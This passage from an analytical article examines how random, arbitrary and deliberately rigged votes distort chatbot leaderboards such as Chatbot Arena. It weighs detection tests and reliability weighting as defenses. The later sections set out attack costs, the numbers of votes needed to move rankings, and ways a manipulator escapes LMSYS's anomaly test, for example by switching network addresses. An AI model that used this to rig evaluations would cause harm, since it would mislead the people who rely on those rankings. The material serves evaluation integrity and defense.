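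Random votes also make it harder to tell two models apart. They shrink the lead by the factor 1 − r but leave its margin of error about the same. Since the margin falls with the square root of the number of votes, the votes needed to separate two close models grow by about

```
1 / (1 − r)²
```

which is 1.23 for r = 10% and 2.04 for r = 30%. For two models with a true split of 51 to 49, it takes about 9,600 decisive votes between them before the lead exceeds its 95% margin of error. With 10% random votes it takes about 11,900, and with 30% about 19,600. If the site could recognize and delete the random votes, it would need only 13,700 in the last case, so a random vote is worse than a missing one.

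*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a similar penalty for a method of training chatbots on human preferences that uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that chance flips a share ε of the preferences, and proves an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). If a share r of votes are random, about half of them pick the wrong answer, so ε is r/2 and the factor becomes 1/(1 − r). Offsetting that factor takes 1/(1 − r)² times as many votes.

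They also point out that noise biases the odds, and that more votes can't remove this bias. If r is known, solving the first formula for p corrects it. But an observed win rate of 65% is consistent with a true rate of 65% with no random votes, 66.7% with 10%, or 71.4% with 30%, and the votes between two models aren't enough to determine which is right.

### Estimating the share of random votes

Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate the share of random votes on Chatbot Arena, because nobody has studied how carefully its average visitor votes. The 2024 expert checks allow a rough attempt. Visitors and experts judged the same battles, so questions with no better answer should pull both groups' win rates toward 50%. If visitors' win rates are closer to 50% than the experts', random votes could be the reason.

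The table shows LMSYS's win rates for GPT-4-Turbo converted to Elo points, along with two estimates of r, the share of random votes. The first is the value of r that would turn each expert's win rate into the visitors' win rate. The second assumes that attentive visitors agree with an expert as often as the two experts agree with each other, and that random voters agree with an expert half the time.

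| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in visitors' votes | 254 points | 203 points |
| Gap in expert 1's votes | 370 points | 269 points |
| Gap in expert 2's votes | 329 points | 370 points |
| Random share implied by win rates | 15% to 21% | 19% to 33% |
| Random share implied by agreement | 36% | 3% |

The visitors' gap is smaller than either expert's in both pairings, which is the compression the formula predicts. But the two methods should give the same share, and their results are far apart. Some of the difference is surely sampling error, since each column seems to rest on only 160 battles. Visitors' mistakes may also not be random. For example, overlooking factual errors favors whichever model makes convincing ones. The compression is worth taking seriously, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it comes from people who clicked without reading.

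*RSI Arena* provides more direct evidence from a much smaller site. It counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, and it dropped every vote from any browser whose votes mostly failed this test. These rules and some further cleaning removed 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) in the first round and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second.

Its battles with an off-topic answer suggest lower shares of careless votes. Someone choosing at random would pass half of these checks, so the few failures imply that about 4% of votes were random in the first round and 7% in the second. The reading-time test probably also removed some honest votes, since a quick look is enough when one answer is obviously broken. Neither estimate applies to Arena, because many of the voters were attending a research conference. Still, 10% seems a reasonable figure to test on a public site, and 30% a pessimistic one.

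### When noise changes the order

If random votes make up the same share of every pair's battles, they narrow the gap between the two models' win rates but, on average, don't change which model wins more often. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores also keep their order if every pair counts equally, because the fit then ranks models by their average win rate.

Random votes can change the order of the models if the pairs don't count equally, because large gaps shrink by a greater percentage than small ones. For example, suppose two equally good models are both 400 points above a weak one. The first has been compared only with the weak model, so 10% random votes reduce its lead to 327 points. The second is connected to the weak model through a chain of three opponents, which divides the 400 points into four steps of 100. Each step shrinks to about 90 points, so its lead is 358, and it looks 31 points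 better than the first. Real models face many opponents, so the distortion should be much smaller, and the weighting LMSYS described in 2024 guards against it by making all pairs count equally.

Noise that affects some models more than others is a bigger concern. Suppose two leading models win 60% and 59% of their battles against the same opponents. If 15% of the votes on the first model are random and none of the votes on the second are, the first model's win rate falls to 58.5%, below the second model's 59%.

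Arena draws the two models after the visitor has sent a prompt, so inattentive visitors can't end up mostly with one model at any given moment. They could still be more common in some weeks, for example if a famous model's launch brings in curious newcomers. People may also be more likely to quit reading long answers partway, which would add noise to the results of wordy models.

Votes separate some pairs of models more sharply than others. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this for related models in the public log of 1.8 million votes. After dropping ties, they estimated how steeply the odds of winning rise with the gap between two models' scores. For two versions of the same model, the odds rose 1.37 times as steeply as for unrelated models. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.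 For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

Their explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare those details, while a choice between unrelated models is more a matter of taste. Under the noise formula, a factor of 1.37 would result if about 27% of the votes between unrelated models were coin tosses and none of the votes between versions were. Arbitrary votes are a more likely cause than random clicking, since visitors don't know which kind of pair they will get.

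When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this unevenness, the order of the models barely changed. The factor for versions of one model falls from 1.37 to 1.19 when ties count as half wins, partly because near-copies tie more often. Correcting for the relationship between models doesn't rule out other sources of uneven noise, such as a change in the visitors over time.

### A simulation with 10% random votes

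Zhao and colleagues used a public Chatbot Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes on 64 models to test how random votes affect the ranking. They treated the recorded votes as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random ones, and recomputed the ranking. The table gives the ranks of three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
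| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small share of poor votes can noticeably change the ranking.

The rank changes look mostly like luck. Llama-2-13B fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%, and a systematic effect would not normally reverse direction as the noise increased. The paper gives one rank for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars, so another random draw might have moved the same models by much less or much more.

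All three models were in the middle of the table, where neighbors' scores are often close, and none had many votes. Together they appeared in less than 10% of the battles, an average of fewer than about 1,900 each. By comparison, the second-place model on Arena's leaderboard of 18 November 2026 had 20,779 votes. For a model with 1,900 votes, replacing a tenth of them at random typically moves the score by 3 or 4 Elo points, but the score already has a standard error of about 8 points because there are so few votes. The simulated noise was therefore smaller than the ranking's existing uncertainty, and a new sample of perfectly careful votes could have moved these models just as far.

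Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that random changes to the same dataset barely affected the overall order. But they changed at most 30 votes, and 10% of the dataset is more than 5,000. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how far a typical model would move in the ranking over many runs with 10% random votes.

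### Four careful raters who disagreed

Zhao and colleagues studied arbitrary votes under conditions that made carelessness unlikely. They recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. They used questions with no agreed answer, such as "How can the education system be improved?"

The students compared answers from four models in four pairings. They judged each pair on thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style, because the researchers considered picking an overall winner too vague a task.

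Agreement was very low. The paper prints Fleiss' kappa multiplied by 100, so 17.18 in its results means a kappa of 0.17.

| Pairing | Thesis | Organization | Reasoning | Perspectives | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
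| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Eighteen of the 20 values are below 0.2. Five are negative (one rounds to zero), meaning the students agreed less often than chance would predict. The average is about 0.06, which would mean two students agreed 53% of the time if both answers had been equally popular.

Kappa may overstate the disagreement if the students usually preferred the same model, and the paper doesn't report the raw agreement rates needed to check this. It also doesn't give the number of questions, so it is hard to say whether the difference between 0.27 and −0.12 is due to chance.

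The study is strong evidence that careful people can disagree almost completely, but its questions were chosen to be subjective, so it doesn't show how often this happens on an arena. Agreement was much higher on SciArena, with a kappa of 0.76, and lasting differences of opinion seemed to explain most of the disagreement there. The cause of the four students' disagreement is unclear because they judged each pair only once. They may have had firm but different tastes, or they may have struggled to choose and would have answered differently a week later.

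### Whether arbitrary votes are noise

Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are not noise. If the leading models do equally well on many of the questions people really ask, they say, the scores should reflect that. They see arbitrary votes as a problem when a leaderboard has so many open-ended questions that its scores hide real differences in particular skills.

Arbitrary votes, cast on questions with no better answer, shrink the gap between two models' scores just as random votes do. If a share q of questions has no better answer and visitors split evenly on them, A's observed win rate is (1 − q) × p + q/2, where p is now A's win rate on the other questions. When 20% of questions are like this, the smaller gap correctly predicts how often a visitor will prefer one model to the other. But if the gap is smaller because 20% of visitors click without reading, the score understates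 how much people like the better model, since it leaves out the preferences those visitors would have had.

That supports their view on the size of the gap, but arbitrary votes are still an inefficient way to learn that two models are equal on some questions. If 30% of votes are arbitrary, separating two close models takes about twice as many votes as it would with none. If those visitors pressed "tie" instead, the gap under the half-win rule would be the same, but the site would need only 1.43 times as many votes as with none, because ties don't add random noise to the result.

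The share of questions with no better answer varies greatly by topic. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming in Python and 53.3% on movie recommendations, which correspond to Elo gaps of 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough estimates, and the judge was closely related to GPT-4, but the difference between the two topics is too large to be due to chance alone.

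Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to questions that distinguish between models. This would widen the gaps between models' scores, so ranking them would take fewer votes, but it would also change what the score measures. A leaderboard that counted game programming heavily would test skill better but be less useful to someone who mostly wants to know what to watch. The right weights depend on which purpose the leaderboard serves, and collecting more data can't settle that.

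### Why one vote reveals so little

Random votes are hard to remove because they look the same as arbitrary votes from attentive visitors with no strong preference. Suppose a visitor asks how to improve public transportation and gets two sensible answers. An attentive visitor with no strong preference would pick the second answer half the time, and so would someone who read neither. Asking experts doesn't help, because they would also split between the two answers.

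When a question does have a better answer, disagreement with experts is only limited evidence that a vote was careless. If 10% of votes are random and attentive visitors pick the better answer 90% of the time, 1,000 votes on such questions would include 50 random votes and 90 attentive votes for the worse answer. A vote that contradicts every expert is therefore more likely to be an honest mistake than a random click. Deleting all such votes would remove mostly attentive visitors' votes and make the crowd appear to agree with the experts more than it does.

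A longer record for each voter should help. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings that individual users' votes imply, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. But few visitors vote often enough for this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, found only 42 voters with at least 50 votes in a set of 33,000 early Chatbot Arena battles from about 13,000 network addresses. Those 42 cast 4,321 votes, or 13% of the total.

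## Votes cast to manipulate the ranking

Adversarial votes, unlike random and arbitrary ones, favor a particular model. The voter has chosen the winner before reading the answers, usually because they have a financial stake in a model's rank.

### Who gains from a higher rank

AI companies use arena rankings to market their models, as The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* notes. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. That month, it emerged that the Llama 4 model behind Meta's high place on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. The episode involved no false votes, but it suggests how much a company will do for a good rank.

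Betting markets also give people with no connection to an AI company a motive to manipulate the ranking. According to Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31*, 2,210 traders exchanged $936,000 on that question in 2025. A year later, a similar market on xAI drew $1 million from 3,380 traders, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of March*. Both markets settled on the company with the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. A one-point lead paid as much as a 100-point lead, however wide the confidence intervals, and a tie went to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

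Traders also bet on the score at which a new Anthropic model would enter the leaderboard. Four such bets, at thresholds ten points apart, drew about $500,000 in trades, according to Struct's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model this year*.

These totals count every trade, so no single manipulator could win that much. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026) describes the calculation a manipulator would make. Suppose a trader pays $10,000 for 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each, and each contract pays $1 if the chosen company comes first. If false votes raise the company's chance of coming first from 20% to 70%, the expected payout rises from $10,000 to $35,000. On average, the scheme is profitable if the votes cost less than $25,000. Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making the threat seem serious, but the arithmetic is correct. One of the markets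 it describes will pay out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 December 2026.

### Why directed votes do not average out

If a share s of a model's votes comes from people who always vote for it, and it wins a share p of the rest, then

```
observed win rate = (1 − s) × p + s
```

A model that wins 60% of its battles is about 70 Elo points above its average opponent. If 10% of the votes in its battles were replaced with random ones, its win rate would fall to 59% and its lead to 63 points. If that 10% all went to the model instead, its win rate would rise to 64% and its lead to 100 points.

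Random votes partly cancel each other out. Among 1,000 of them, one side typically ends up about 32 votes ahead, whereas 1,000 directed votes put the chosen side 1,000 ahead. If the share of directed votes stays the same, collecting more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong score.

Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of vote on the same three models in their dataset of about 55,000 battles.

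| Model | Original rank | 10% random | 10% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The random votes had no consistent effect, but the adversarial votes raised all three models in the ranking. Zhao and colleagues report rises of four, nine and seven places, although the ranks they print for Llama-2-13B are eleven places apart.

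The 10% most likely means 10% of each model's own battles, which is fewer than about 190 votes on average. Ten percent of the whole dataset would be more than 5,000 votes, and that many extra wins should have put a model with fewer than 2,000 battles at the top of the ranking.

These ranks are rough, like those with random votes. Llama-2-7B fell two places with only 1% adversarial votes in its favor. That could be chance, or the simulated attacker may have mistaken other models for Llama and voted for them.

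### How many votes it would take

Two larger simulations used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker votes only when the target model seems to be in the battle. The simulation assumes that the attacker identifies the target correctly 95% of the time and that the site counts every vote. The table shows some of the results. An interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, whether or not a vote follows, and the last column compares the added votes with the model's existing votes.

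| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions | Added votes relative to the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| 5th to 4th (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| 5th to 1st (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| 129th to 125th (LLaMA-13B) | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

The number of votes needed to move a model in the ranking depends on how many votes it already has and how far its score is from those of its neighbors. Huang and colleagues say that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125, partly because it already had 77,509. Relative to the number of votes the target model already had, these figures are broadly in line with the simulation by Zhao and colleagues.

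Getting enough interactions may be the harder part of the attack. If the site draws evenly from 129 models, a particular model appears in about one battle in 65, so the attacker must send about 65 prompts for each useful vote. At the site's traffic in August 2024, moving Claude from fifth to first would have required about as many interactions as the number of battles the whole site recorded in a month, and the site's operators would probably notice that.

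Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, report that a few hundred votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. They count every battle the attacker takes part in, so their figure should be compared with the number of interactions in Huang and colleagues' work, which is in the tens of thousands. Huang and colleagues' vote figures are only a few times higher than Min and colleagues', but they don't include every battle.

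The difference comes from using battles between two other models, which the other simulation leaves unused. Votes in these battles can change the target's rank because one fit produces all the scores. In one simulation, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places with up to about 27,000 added votes, while the same number of ordinary votes moved it up by one. So although a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, they are not enough to raise it 15 places.

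Min and colleagues also assume more about the attacker, who has to identify both models in every battle rather than only one, as in the other simulation. Their initial test even gives the attacker the models' real names and leaves out other visitors' votes, and they present it as an upper bound on what the method can do. Their other tests hide the names and use a tenth of the historical record to stand in for other visitors' votes.

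### What later safeguards and data change

All three simulations count only the votes that reach the ranking. Nobody outside Arena knows what share of an attacker's votes its filters remove. If that share is f, the attacker has to cast 1/(1 − f) times as many votes, so a filter that catches 90% raises the number needed from 700 to 7,000.

Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and daily voting limits when these studies appeared, and its developers were adding logins and further bot checks in early 2025. Since 17 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. On 13 January 2026, it began applying its vote filters more consistently, and rankings changed only slightly. The small change could mean that there were few bad votes to remove or that the filters missed most of them.

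The growth of the record from 1.7 million to 9.2 million text votes helps less than it might seem, because the target's own record matters most. For a rough estimate, suppose a model has W wins against opponents of about equal strength. Then k added wins raise its score by

```
400 × log10(1 + k / W)
```

In November 2026, the top two models were 7 points apart. A model with 20,000 votes, half of them wins, would need about 410 more accepted votes to close a gap of that size. A model with 1,000 votes would need about 21.

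According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can enter the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, though it usually has more. A score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily more than offset the effect of 21 false votes.

Arena also shows new and leading models more often than others, so each vote on them takes fewer interactions. The ratio of 65 to 1 may therefore be much too high for the models that bettors care about. When Zhao and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the live site in October 2024, a fifth of the answers came from a family of models that launched two days later.

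The safeguards have probably made manipulation much harder than it was in the simulations, but it is easier when models' scores are close or a model has few votes. Without Arena's figures on how many false votes it catches, the published vote counts aren't enough to estimate how hard manipulation would be today.

### Known attempts and unproven claims

A simulation can show that enough accepted votes would change the ranking, but not that anyone has cast them. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues published a note from Chatbot Arena saying it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The two research teams had privately warned the site in August and September 2024, and they ran their experiments offline.

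Zhao and colleagues tested the live site by sending it 100 prompts. Their program successfully submitted votes, all of them ties so as not to favor any model. The site therefore accepted automated votes at the time, but these may not have reached the published ranking, because the site also filters votes after accepting them.

In March 2025, a Reddit user claimed to have rigged the ranking and profited from bets on it. Other users put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, but none of these claims has been verified. The first user also suggested that companies such as Google were probably doing the same. Someone posting under the name of a Google employee denied it.

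The platform disputed the claim, replying that it had several layers of protection, that a simple script would not get past them, and that people may not notice when the site filters out their votes. It also promised a test showing that such an attack fails. The post then came down, reportedly at the platform's request. Critics pointed out that the platform had not said it found and removed these particular votes.

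Even proof that the user profited would not show that the false votes changed the ranking. The favored company's model might have come first anyway, so the user could have won the bets even if the site had discarded every false vote. Only the site's records could show which votes counted.

Outsiders may now have less data to check. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names. In its April 2026 policy, it promises to share only a fraction of the data it collects.

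No confirmed case of a manipulated Arena ranking seems to have emerged since. Castle's 2026 article describes Arena as a possible target, but its main example is from music streaming. In June 2026, a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart while traders on the betting site Kalshi were wagering on whether the singer would have a number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. Winning bettors could have made about 20 times their stake. There is no public proof that bettors bought the streams.

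The same delay could matter for Arena. A filter that catches false votes after two days would protect the long-run ranking, but not a market that settles on the score shown at noon.

### What the defenses cost

Huang and colleagues judge defenses by how much they add to the price of an attack. If an attacker needs N interactions and each account allows at most m, then

```
total cost = preparation + (N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per interaction
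```

with N/m rounded up. They estimate preparation at $440, which would be nearly the whole cost on a site with no defenses.

Requiring people to sign in makes manipulation harder because an attacker needs many email addresses or phone numbers, while an honest visitor needs only one and already has it. But people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Some will leave, and others may avoid personal or embarrassing questions. Huang and colleagues do not measure either effect.

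If requiring sign-in drove away half the voters, a margin of error of 5 points would grow to about 7. The change in who votes could matter more, because extra votes from the people who stay can't replace the views of those who leave. LMArena's older policy mentioned plans for an optional login, which would avoid most of these problems but offer less protection against manipulation unless votes from anonymous visitors counted for less.

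Limits on votes per account reduce m. Most honest visitors vote too rarely to reach a generous limit, so it would mainly affect the few who vote a lot. In the early battles that Liu and colleagues studied, a lifetime limit of 50 votes would have removed about 7% of all votes, all from the 42 most active voters. Limits per network address would also penalize people who share an address.

Huang and colleagues estimate that refusing to count votes on repeated prompts would raise an attacker's cost to about $2.20 per interaction. At that price, the 45,000 interactions needed to move a model from second to first would cost $99,000, compared with $440 for preparation alone. The rule would be much less effective against an attack that needs only a few hundred interactions, and it would also discard honest votes, since many people ask chatbots the same things.

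Sites can also look for unusual voting, such as a user who favors one model far more than other users do. Visitors don't have to do anything extra, but a filter may exclude sincere voters with unusual tastes. Huang and colleagues found that dishonest voters were easier to detect if the site published slightly altered scores. However, larger alterations put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback for a site whose main product is the ranking.

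They concede that no defense would stop an attacker with enough money. Betting markets could reduce the incentive to attack without requiring anything from voters. Castle suggests capping the size of each market at less than an attack would cost, and delaying payment until the site has checked for fraud.

Restricting who may vote can also make the votes harder to study. On Arena's video leaderboard, anyone in its Discord community could once vote on videos that someone else had requested. Since the video arena moved to the main website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. This closes one route for organized voting, although Arena attributes the change to the move rather than to security. Each video battle now has only one voter, so agreement between raters can no longer be measured.

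## Detecting, filtering and weighting votes

Arena discards some votes before it computes a ranking. It has published more about which prompts it filters than about which voters it filters. Most of the rules in the table come from the changelog Arena has kept since July 2025. The rows on bots and daily limits describe Chatbot Arena in 2024, when Zhao and colleagues listed its controls.

| What the site removes or limits | Published detail | Share of votes removed |
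|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to reveal a model's name | An AI classifier labels the conversation | Under 4% |
| Heavily repeated prompts | Applies to the most common 0.5% of prompts | About 10% |
| Voters with unusual patterns | In use since September 2025 | No figure |
| A model matched against itself | In use since October 2025 | Very few |
| Suspected bots | Checks by Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA | No figure |
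| Votes from one network address | A daily limit | No figure |

The keyword filter the site used in 2024 would also catch a harmless request for an essay about Anthropic. The classifier looks for attempts to identify the model, such as "What is your name?"

Arena counts how often each distinct prompt appears and limits how many votes it keeps on each of the most common 0.5%. This removes about 10% of votes, so those prompts must attract more than a tenth of all votes. A random loss of that size would widen the margins of error by only about 5%, which matters little if the discarded battles mostly began with "hi". But some prompts are common because many people want an answer to them, and the filter gives those less weight than their share of all prompts.

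It is unclear whether the daily limit still exists, because Arena's FAQ says people can vote as often as they like. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, has no rules for filtering votes and points to the changelog for changes in method. In 2024, LMSYS promised to publish its method for identifying unusual users, but the changelog doesn't state what now makes a voter unusual or how many votes on a common prompt Arena keeps. The ranking code that LMArena released doesn't show this either, because it computes scores from a file of votes and has no record of what the filters removed beforehand.

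There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because an attacker who knows a threshold can stay just below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena may have kept the details of its model sampling private for this reason. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows adjustments to how often models appear, to protect "leaderboard integrity". However, secrecy means that outsiders have to trust the filters without being able to check them.

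### Correcting a bias without deleting votes

Arena sometimes keeps votes that it knows to be biased and adjusts for the bias when fitting its ranking model. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Visitors' votes in these battles were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model they had been talking to.

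On 12 May, Arena began counting these votes in its leaderboards, with an extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula for each bias. In simplified form,

```
log-odds that A wins = a − b + β × (direct-chat battle) + γ × (same company)
```

where A is on the left. The last term is positive if A's company made the earlier model, negative if B's did, and zero otherwise. If β were 0.1, the left answer would win 52.5% of direct-chat battles between equally good models. The fit would attribute the extra 2.5 points to position instead of to the models that happened to be on the left.

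This approach doesn't require Arena to decide which voters are bad, but it works only for a bias linked to something the site records. The site doesn't record whether a visitor read the answers, so Arena has to look for signs in how the person votes.

### A test for unusual voters

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS published a test that compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models and adds up how surprising each person's votes are. It treats each network address as one person.

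Each pair of models has a fixed order, unrelated to their position on the screen. Leaving ties aside, a vote for the second model counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. The test then computes a p-value for the vote, which is small if the vote is surprising:

```
p = (1 + earlier votes with the same or a higher value) / (1 + all earlier votes)
```

If 199 of 999 earlier voters chose the second model, a new vote for that model has a p-value of (1 + 199) / 1,000, or 0.2.

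The next step combines the p-values with a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher. After j votes, the combined statistic is

```
M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)
```

so every surprising vote increases M. The test compares M with a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2j. This is the distribution M would follow if the user voted like everyone else and the p-values could take any value between 0 and 1.

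LMSYS checks the test statistic M at five randomly chosen points between a user's first and hundredth vote, so that users can't time bad votes to avoid a check. Each check could wrongly flag an honest user, so the test divides its overall error rate, α, equally among the five. At α = 0.1, a check flags the user if M exceeds the 98th percentile of the chi-squared distribution.

If a user always votes for the second model's answer, and one in five earlier voters chose that answer each time, each of the user's votes adds −2 × ln 0.2, or about 3.22, to M.

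| Votes cast | M | Threshold at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.1 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| 15 | 48.3 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 64.4 | 60.4 |

M first passes the threshold at the fifteenth vote. If the user stops after 20 votes, the test detects them only if one of the five checks falls between the fifteenth and twentieth votes, and the probability of that is about 27%. The test will almost certainly detect a user who casts 100 such votes.

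Visitors who vote only a few times are nearly exempt. After three votes the threshold is 15.0, and to reach it a visitor would need to choose, each time, an answer that only about 8% of earlier voters picked.

### What the trial of the test found

To try out the test, LMSYS picked 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as one who typed "hi" 100 times. It compared them with 25 randomly chosen users who had cast at least 50 votes and whose prompts looked normal. The results at α = 0.1 were as follows.

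| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The paper reports a "90% true positive" rate and a true negative rate of 60% to 70%. These figures match the columns of the table, where 13 of the 14 users the test flagged (93%) were unusual and 24 of the 36 it did not flag (67%) were normal. A true positive rate usually means the share of unusual users that a test flags, which here is 13 of 25, or 52%. A true negative rate usually means the share of normal users that it does not flag, which here is 24 of 25, or 96%.

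The 93% also depends on the trial's even mix of users. Suppose that only 2% of 10,000 real visitors are unusual and that the test performs as it did in the trial. It would flag 104 of the 200 unusual visitors and 392 of the 9,800 normal ones, so only 21% of the people it flagged would be unusual. (One false alarm among 25 users is very little evidence, and the true rate could be well under 1% or close to 20%.)

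LMSYS found that the users its test missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. The test may also have missed them because the researchers chose the unusual users by their prompts, whereas the test uses only votes. Someone who types "hi" 100 times may still compare the two greetings honestly. Someone who asks sensible questions but votes without reading the answers would not have been among the 25 users chosen.

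### What the formula overlooks

A vote for the first model in the pair always has a p-value of 1, because its value is 0 and every earlier vote is 0 or higher. Such a vote adds nothing to M, even if hardly anyone else made that choice, so only votes for the second model can make a user look unusual.

In the example, the unpopular answer always came from the second model. If it came from the second model only half the time, the user would add about 1.6 to M per vote. The threshold is always more than 2 per vote, so the test would be very unlikely to flag the user, however many votes they cast.

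Random clicking is harder still to detect. In battles that other voters split 80 to 20, where the popular model appears first half the time, a visitor who picks at random adds about 0.9 to M per vote on average. An attacker promoting a strong model would usually escape detection too. If a model wins more than 37% of its battles, a vote for it adds less than 2 to M, because −2 × ln 0.37 is about 1.99. The leading models, which attract the most money and attention, win far more often than that.

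By this arithmetic, the test can catch people who repeatedly make choices that few others make, but it should miss most careless voters and many manipulators. It is therefore unclear how it caught 13 of the 25 users in the trial. Perhaps their votes were more unusual than random clicks, or the code handled ties or the order of the models differently from the printed formula.

LMSYS called the test a first step and hoped to replace it with a more rigorous method, but the alternatives it had tried were not sensitive enough. Arena may have improved on the test since then, but the changelog doesn't include a formula for the filter Arena introduced in 2025. Zhao and colleagues add that a determined attacker can evade detection by switching network addresses, which resets the count, or by asking open-ended questions, on which no vote looks surprising.

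### A few voters cast many of the votes

Any test of this kind needs a record of each person's votes, but most people cast very few. In the public log that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models, an average of roughly 55 to 70 votes for each of 4,000 to 5,000 network addresses. The other 99% averaged two or three votes each.

A statistical check of individual voters can therefore be used to assess perhaps a fifth of the votes, because the rest come from people who vote too rarely to be judged by their record.

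Because votes are concentrated among busy voters, mistakes about them also affect more data. Wrongly removing an address with 70 votes loses as much data as wrongly removing about 28 ordinary visitors. And if a few thousand busy voters shared an unusual taste, they could pull the scores toward it. Chen and colleagues checked whether busy voters caused the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes. The rise was 1.65 points without the top 1% and 1.71 with them, so busy voters did not cause it. Finding out whether they prefer different models from everyone else would require a separate ranking from their votes.

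### Fitting a reliability weight for each voter

Instead of deciding whether to keep or drop a voter, a site can give each one a weight. In am-ELO, a method that Liu and colleagues proposed, the computer estimates these weights and the models' scores together. It replaces the usual Bradley-Terry formula with

```
P(voter k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ × (a − b)))
```

where a and b are the models' scores and θₖ is the voter's reliability. If A leads B by 1, a voter with a θ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time and a voter with a θ of 1 does so 73% of the time. A voter with a θ of 0 is tossing a coin. A negative θ means that the voter tends to prefer the lower-scored model.

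The weight affects the scores because each vote pushes them in proportion to θ:

```
push on A's score = θₖ × (result − predicted chance that A wins)
```

The result is 1 if the voter picked A, 0 if they picked B, and 0.5 for a tie. For the same difference between the actual and predicted result, a voter with twice the reliability θ changes the scores twice as much. If θ is negative, the change reverses, so a vote for A lowers A's score. The method can therefore use the votes of a person who consistently votes against the ranking.

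If every θ and every score changes sign, all the predictions stay the same, so the votes alone can't determine which version is right. Liu and colleagues therefore require the θ values to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that responsible voters outweigh the rest. Without this rule, two of five runs from random starting points produced one ranking, and the other three produced the reverse.

### How well am-ELO worked

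Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 42 early Chatbot Arena voters who had cast at least 50 votes. These voters averaged about 103 votes each on 20 models.

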